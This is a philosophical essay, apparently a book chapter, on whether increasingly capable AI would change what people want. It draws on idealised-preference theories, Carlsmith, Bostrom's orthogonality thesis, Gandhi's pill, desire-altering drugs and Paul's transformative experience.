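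Ruan proposes measuring something's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. This resembles Sen and Nussbaum's reason for distrusting the contentment of people who have adapted to very little. It also has a similar drawback, because somebody has to decide what counts as flourishing, and people who love the game may disagree. Ruan gives no formula and says these choices should come before any calculation.

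The proposals so far assume that AI might change people's wants too much. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, worry that it might change them too little. They model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Numbers represent each person's values, V, the assistant's picture of those values, M, and the values that best suit current conditions, E. The assistant updates its picture at a rate λ:

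M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

People's values, V, change through random exploration and the influence of their neighbours. People also learn from experience, which moves their values towards E by w(E − V), where w is how fast they learn. The assistant moves their values towards M, its picture of what they value, by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. Because that picture is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls people back towards what they used to value.

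If conditions change at a steady speed v, and we leave out exploration and neighbours, the equations imply that people's values will eventually trail behind conditions by (v/w)(1 + α/λ). If conditions move by 1 unit a year and w is 0.5, people without assistants will be 2 units behind. With an assistant for which α and λ are both 0.2, they will be 4 units behind. If the assistant updates its picture half as fast, so that λ is 0.1, they will be 6 units behind.

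In Tomašev and colleagues' model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values. If the picture and the values are equally out of date, people go on trusting the assistant and may not notice the problem. The researchers call this a trust trap and conclude that assistants should adapt as people and conditions change.

This model is not evidence about real users, and it assumes the backward pull rather than demonstrating it. An assistant that introduced people to new ideas might have the opposite effect. But the model shows how AI could affect what people want by preventing their wants from changing. If a survey found that people's values had hardly changed after twenty years of living with AI, the result would seem to support the independence claim, even if those values would have changed a great deal without AI.

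## Would people want different things if they knew more or could change themselves?

Suppose people built a superintelligence that only answered questions, truthfully and in words they could understand. A man could ask it what life as a doctor would be like for him, whether his religion was true, or why his marriages kept failing. After a year of its answers, he might want quite different things, even though the system had never tried to influence him.

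A person's idealised preferences, as philosophers call them, are what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well. Defenders of the independence claim can use this idea to restate it. They can concede that ignorance distorts what people want today, but say that what people would want with all the facts depends only on their characters and the facts. On this view, a superintelligence would help people discover what they had wanted deep down, and those deeper wants would be the same whether or not anyone built it.

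### What a well-informed person would want

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person vividly and repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind. He described this as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, who should ask whether he would prefer the new post after this treatment. Perhaps only a boyhood fear of disappointing his father keeps him at Harvard, and it fades whenever he reminds himself that his father died years ago.

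Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt's version of the theory requires knowledge only of established facts, while other versions require full or perfect information. Superintelligent scientists would establish many more facts, so on Brandt's version, what it is rational for the professor to want could change as machines improved. The restated independence claim needs the full-information version, because full information doesn't depend on what anyone has discovered.

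Peter Railton's version does use full information. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who understood his own body would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want for the real one because the two are in different situations. Someone who knew everything would not want to see a doctor, but the real Lonnie might need one. According to *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton designed his account to avoid the mistake of treating what the informed person wants for himself as what is good for the real one.

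*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to all of humanity, to specify what a superintelligence should do on our behalf. It begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A does what he said, but Fred would have asked for box B if he had known.

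Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence should act on what people would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He also imagines people having "grown up farther together", since they form their wishes partly by talking to each other. The system should act only where these wishes agree, and it should give more weight to strong, settled ones. A firm wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%.

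Yudkowsky also considers how far an extrapolated wish is from the person's present self. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B. He might accept other wishes only after a long education, and some he might never understand. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want an AI system's code to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and he would probably write a different system depending on how those years went. If the same is true of his other wishes, the facts about him today may not determine what he wants deep down.

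### Would informed people agree?

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from motives she already has. In his example, from a Henry James story, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army, as his ancestors did, but Owen hates everything about military life. His family may say he has a reason to enlist anyway, but Williams thought such claims are false. A superintelligence could tell Owen every fact about the army, and he would still have no reason to join unless he could reason soundly from something he cared about to enlisting.

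If Williams is right, a machine could give people reasons only by appealing to what already motivates them, which supports the normative reading of the independence claim. His view gives less support to the causal reading, because he thought that deliberation includes imagination, which can create new desires and destroy old ones. With the machine's help, Owen might imagine life in a regiment and find to his surprise that he longed for the companionship.

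Michael Smith agrees that reasons depend on what people would want after ideal deliberation, but he argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational people would all want the same things to happen in the same circumstances. He counts a person's tastes among her circumstances, so rational people could still order different drinks. He thinks this convergence is part of what we mean by a reason, because people who argue about what to do assume there is an answer to find. He also thinks moral argument has already produced much agreement, for example about slavery.

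People's final goals now conflict, so they could all converge only if some people's goals changed. If Smith is right that full rationality would bring about this convergence, a superintelligence that made everyone fully rational would refute the causal reading. Smith admits that the convergence might not happen. Agreement about slavery is also ambiguous evidence, because people with different starting points might agree about slavery and still disagree about how much to sacrifice for strangers.

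Some moral realists would expect an even larger change. They think that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone wants, and that a person who fully grasps one will be motivated by it. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* suggests that machines trying to understand the universe might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and that knowing this might transform any rational being's desires. Humans who understood the discovery would then change their final goals too. They might not want this change beforehand, because humans might hardly matter to that purpose.

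However, a person who believes a moral truth because a reliable machine reported it may not understand it. A man can accept on authority that his work harms people and feel no urge to stop. If humans couldn't follow the machine's reasoning, they might change their beliefs and still want the same things.

On Smith's view and on this kind of realism, people would have good reason to change what they want, but the reason would not come from AI capability. It would have existed in 1850, when nobody could point it out. So a defender of the normative reading could say that growing capability only informs people of reasons they already had, without giving them new ones. That defence is correct, but it would do little to reassure someone who hoped to keep wanting what she wants now.

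### One mind and many lives

It isn't obvious why what people would want if they knew more should matter more than what they actually want. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealising a person's desires to repairing a watch. We repair a watch because there is a correct time that it might fail to show. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, Enoch argues, those desires can't be mistaken, so there is no reason to correct them.

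Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of her options. If she wants to find her favourite ice cream, she should clear her palate between flavours and taste them in different orders, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These precautions only ensure that she is responding to the ice cream, and don't assume that some flavour is really the best.

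This reply works well for ice cream, but whole lives are harder to try out. Sobel himself had argued in 1994 that no single mind could know firsthand what all of a person's possible lives would be like. One of his examples was an Amish life. Knowing little about the alternatives is part of what that life is like, so someone who knew them all could not experience it as an Amish person does.

Rosati (1995) raises a similar problem for what she calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts, in which the advisor surveys all of a person's possible lives. A woman might be choosing between life as a nun and life as a trial lawyer. Her advisor would need faith to appreciate the first life from the inside, and might need a taste for combat to appreciate the second. If the advisor has its own personality, that will affect how it sees both lives, but if it has none, it is hard to see why it would prefer either.

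One suggestion is for the advisor to live each life in turn, forgetting the previous one, and remember them all at the end. But the advisor must still have some character when remembering them, and a sceptic may remember prayer very differently from how it felt at the time.

Rosati also doubts that such an advisor would have any authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A devout woman may learn that her fully informed self would have lost her faith, and see no reason to take advice from an unbeliever. Rosati adds that people's ideals about who to be may conflict with their present motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that these ideals are part of a person's motives, so an advisor could take them into account.

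A more modest reply is that nobody has to compare every possible life. Sobel describes someone who has never tasted pineapple and doesn't want to, but would love it. She can discover that by tasting it, without trying other ways of life. So better-informed people may have definite preferences about food, medicine and perhaps which town to live in, but not about what sort of person to become.

### Which ideal self?

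Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who also writes about AI risk, thinks there are many ways to idealise a person and that they may lead to different wants. He doubts that any fact makes one way the right one.

He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether she wants her own advantage or other people's good deep down then depends on whether her ideal self has read the book. She would consider the book brainwashing before reading it and a revelation afterwards.

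Letting her decide which process to trust doesn't fully solve the problem, because people are often unsure which to trust, and their present opinions about how to reflect could be as mistaken as any others. Asking which process she would choose if she were idealised doesn't help, because we would first need to know how to idealise her. Her approval afterwards isn't enough either, since converted Bob approved of his conversion too.

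Full information might not do much to narrow down what a person would want either. Someone who reads the Stoics before falling in love may end up with different values than if she had read them afterwards. The superintelligence that only answers questions has to tell people things in some order, so it could influence what they end up wanting even if nobody intended it to.

Carlsmith considers two replies. One is that all reasonable processes might converge, and the other is that it doesn't matter much if they don't, as long as they agree about a good deal. He thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now. Yudkowsky relies on something similar when he asks a superintelligence to be slow to say yes and quick to hear no. He says that if our distant future selves would probably love cheesecake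 for reasons we can't yet understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with it but quite a good reason not to destroy it.

These replies save part of the restated independence claim. People may already have some deep wants that a superintelligence could reveal, including many aversions. But where reasonable processes lead to different wants, people will have no deeper want to discover. Carlsmith concludes that they will have to create their values by choosing, and that they may reject an ideal self whose values repel them, even if every process leads to that self.

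### Could people learn everything and keep their goals?

The human counterpart of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that people could become far better informed and still keep their final goals, whatever those goals are. For example, a miser could learn all of economics, psychology and history and still love gold.

Bostrom draws support from Hume but argues that his own thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. Both points apply to humans too. The miser might sincerely believe that he ought to give his gold away but love it too much to do it. Or he might be brilliant at planning but unable to see what is wrong with hoarding.

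The human thesis, like Bostrom's, is about what is possible, so we can't infer from it what well-informed people would probably want. Bostrom describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible minds. Better information might shift most people's goals in the same direction simply because their brains are similar, even if it didn't change the goals of a few very unusual people.

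*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) sets out an argument from Hume that final goals can't be learned. If a person changes a final goal for a reason, she must have found that it failed some further standard, and that standard was her real final goal. If she changes it for no reason, the change is arbitrary and she has learned nothing. Yet Dickens's Scrooge seems to have learned something when he came to value good company over money. A Humean would say he always wanted happiness and found a better way to get it, but Petersen thinks a goal that vague explains very little.

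Petersen proposes instead that people can test their final goals for coherence, meaning how well the goals fit with each other and with what they believe. Coherence can rule out some goals, but he thinks it is too formal to count as a goal itself. Scrooge, for example, could have noticed that his love of money did not fit with his grief for his sister, without treating either as fixed.

Kantians hope that coherence alone would make people moral. Christine Korsgaard argues that trying to act consistently commits a person to respecting others. Allan Gibbard replies that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim at as much suffering as possible. Petersen finds Korsgaard's claim too controversial to rely on and adds that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. An AI system that can copy itself will find no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant, or between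 its goals and those of the people who made it. He thinks it might therefore try to fit everyone's goals together, which is close to reasoning ethically.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical in this way at about 30%. The argument is weaker for humans, because people can't split or copy themselves, and their separate bodies make the line between self and others look sharp. Gibbard's Caligula could read Petersen's paper, understand it and remain unmoved. So the human counterpart of the orthogonality thesis is probably true as a claim about what is possible. But most people are less coherent than Caligula. They have many half-formed, conflicting goals, and new information can change how much weight they give each one without refuting Hume.

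### Wanting to want something else

Information can change what people want only through their thinking, but a drug or a brain implant can do it directly. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose doctors had implanted electrodes in his brain to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some months later he heard Johnny Cash on the radio and began to listen to almost nothing else. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is hard to square with Stigler and Becker's view that a growing love of music comes from growing skill, because a skill is unlikely to disappear when a battery runs down.

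Drugs can also change cravings. In a nine-week trial by Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025), adults with alcohol use disorder who took semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, reported less craving for alcohol than those who took a placebo. The trial had only 48 participants, and the Dutch patient was a single case, but both suggest that desires depend on brain processes that medicine can affect. An AI system that understood those processes much better might help people change their desires precisely and deliberately, which nobody can do now.

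The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained in 1971 why somebody might want to change their own desires. People have second-order desires, or desires about what to want. He describes two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wishes it would stop driving him to take the drug, while the other is happy with it. A pill that removed the craving would give the first addict what he wants but deprive the second of a desire he is happy to have. Frankfurt also imagines a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Whether he took the pill might depend on his mood.

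Yudkowsky wants to respect second-order desires, so his idealised people are "more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others from Steve. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. If Fred's hatred faded, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky thinks that if people routinely modified themselves, we would view such regret much as we view Fred's disappointment when he opens the wrong box.

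However, it is unclear why a second-order desire should take priority. Sobel notes that Michael Smith raised this objection to followers of Hume, who have no obvious reason to favour a second-order desire over a stronger desire. And some second-order desires are clearly worse than the desires they are meant to change. A gay teenager whose family has taught him to be ashamed may wish that he didn't fall in love with boys. If a drug could grant his wish, many people would say that he should be treated for the shame instead.

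### Gandhi's pill

There is also an argument that people with coherent goals would refuse most such drugs. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to die and would know that taking the pill would lead him to kill, so he would refuse it, even though he would be glad about the killings afterwards.

Bostrom generalises this into what he calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. If people reason like Gandhi, their final goals might stay the same even if technology could change them.

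The argument is strongest for goals that concern the world or other people. A mother wants her son to be safe even if she stops caring about him, so she would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him. Many other desires are what Derek Parfit called conditional on their own persistence, meaning that a person wants the thing only for as long as she still wants it. A man who enjoys collecting stamps needn't be troubled by a future in which he has no stamps and no interest in them, so he has little reason to refuse a pill that would end his interest, or to mind if it fades on its own.

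Gandhi might also lose his goal gradually. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. After one pill he would almost certainly still never kill, and he could do a great deal of good with the money. But each pill leaves him less opposed to murder when he considers the next one. He approves of every step, although the original Gandhi would have been appalled by the man he finally becomes. He could guard against this by committing to a limit in advance, for instance by giving a friend something precious to destroy if he ever took more than five pills.

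Humans often seem happy to let their values change. Bostrom suggests that this is partly because they don't know exactly what their values are, and partly because some of their goals are about what goals to have. Someone may want to become more compassionate for its own sake. She may also want to care sincerely about keeping her promises because others may then trust her more. And a person with conflicting goals may give one up to end the conflict.

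Bostrom's best example is parenthood. People who don't much like children sometimes decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. They may want to be the sort of person who loves someone in that way, or to have the experiences and the place in society that parents have. Either way, the new final goal comes from an old one. But the new parents may soon care far more about the child than they ever did about becoming parents.

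### Choosing what to become

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some decisions in the usual way, by imagining the possible outcomes and comparing them. An experience can teach someone what it is like, which she couldn't have learned otherwise, and it can also change what she cares about most. Paul thinks that having a child often does both. Her other example is the chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say it is marvellous but that no human could understand why. You can't compare the two lives because you can't imagine being a vampire, and your friends' advice may not help because becoming vampires may have changed what they care about.

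A superintelligence might be able to predict accurately how much a woman would value being a parent, by studying thousands of parents who resembled her before they had children. But she would still have to decide whether to go by her present values or her future ones.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that she should take a weighted average of the two. Suppose that at present she values a childless life at 8 and life as a parent at 5. If she stays childless, she will go on valuing that life at 8. If she has a child, she will come to value being a parent at 10. Let w be the weight she gives to her future self's values, and 1 − w the weight she gives to her present ones. Staying childless is worth 8 whatever the weight. Having a child is worth

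5(1 − w) + 10w = 5 + 5w

This is more than 8 when w is above 0.6. She should therefore have a child if she gives her future self two-thirds of the weight, but not if she weights both selves equally. The superintelligence could tell her the 10, but it isn't obvious that any fact about her determines w. If she had to work out w from her values, she would need to know which self's values to use.

Paul's own answer is that she should ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she will become. Some people do want that, but it is an odd reason to take Gandhi's pill and would be a poor basis for editing a dozen desires a year. A drug that alters desires may also lack a safeguard that parenthood has. Parents change over years of looking after a real child and can tell others what happened to them and why, while someone who took a pill to enjoy filing might have no explanation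 to give beyond the pill itself.

### When people can choose their wants

If AI let people change their desires at will, they would have to rank their possible future desires along with other outcomes. The causal reading of the independence claim says that growing AI capability won't change what people want. That reading is weakest here, because whether their wants changed would depend on what they decided.

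A defender could reply that people would use their existing wants to decide which ones to change, so their deepest wants would survive. That is plausible for the mother who refuses to become indifferent to her son. It is less plausible for wants that matter to people only as long as they have them, or that cause pain and achieve nothing. In a solved world, the medical researcher whose brother was cured by an AI system could ask to lose her wish that patients needed her. Unlike the fox, she would know why her attitude had changed. She would still love her brother, but she would no longer miss being needed. Many people in her position might make the same choice, and humans could then stop wanting to be needed within a generation.

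The reply also assumes that people would decide for themselves. Employers might prefer staff who had changed themselves to enjoy dull work, and someone who didn't want to change might struggle to find a job. Parents might choose for their children, who would grow up endorsing the choice. Laws could forbid some of these changes, but then a parliament would be deciding which wants people keep.

If everybody refused every offer to change what they want, their wants would stay as they are and the causal reading would be true, though not for the reason its defenders usually have in mind. At present, a widow misses her husband whether she likes it or not. If a drug could end her grief in a week, she might turn it down because she thought he deserved to be missed. A survey would show no change in what she wanted, but she would now be choosing it, and she could change her mind the following year.
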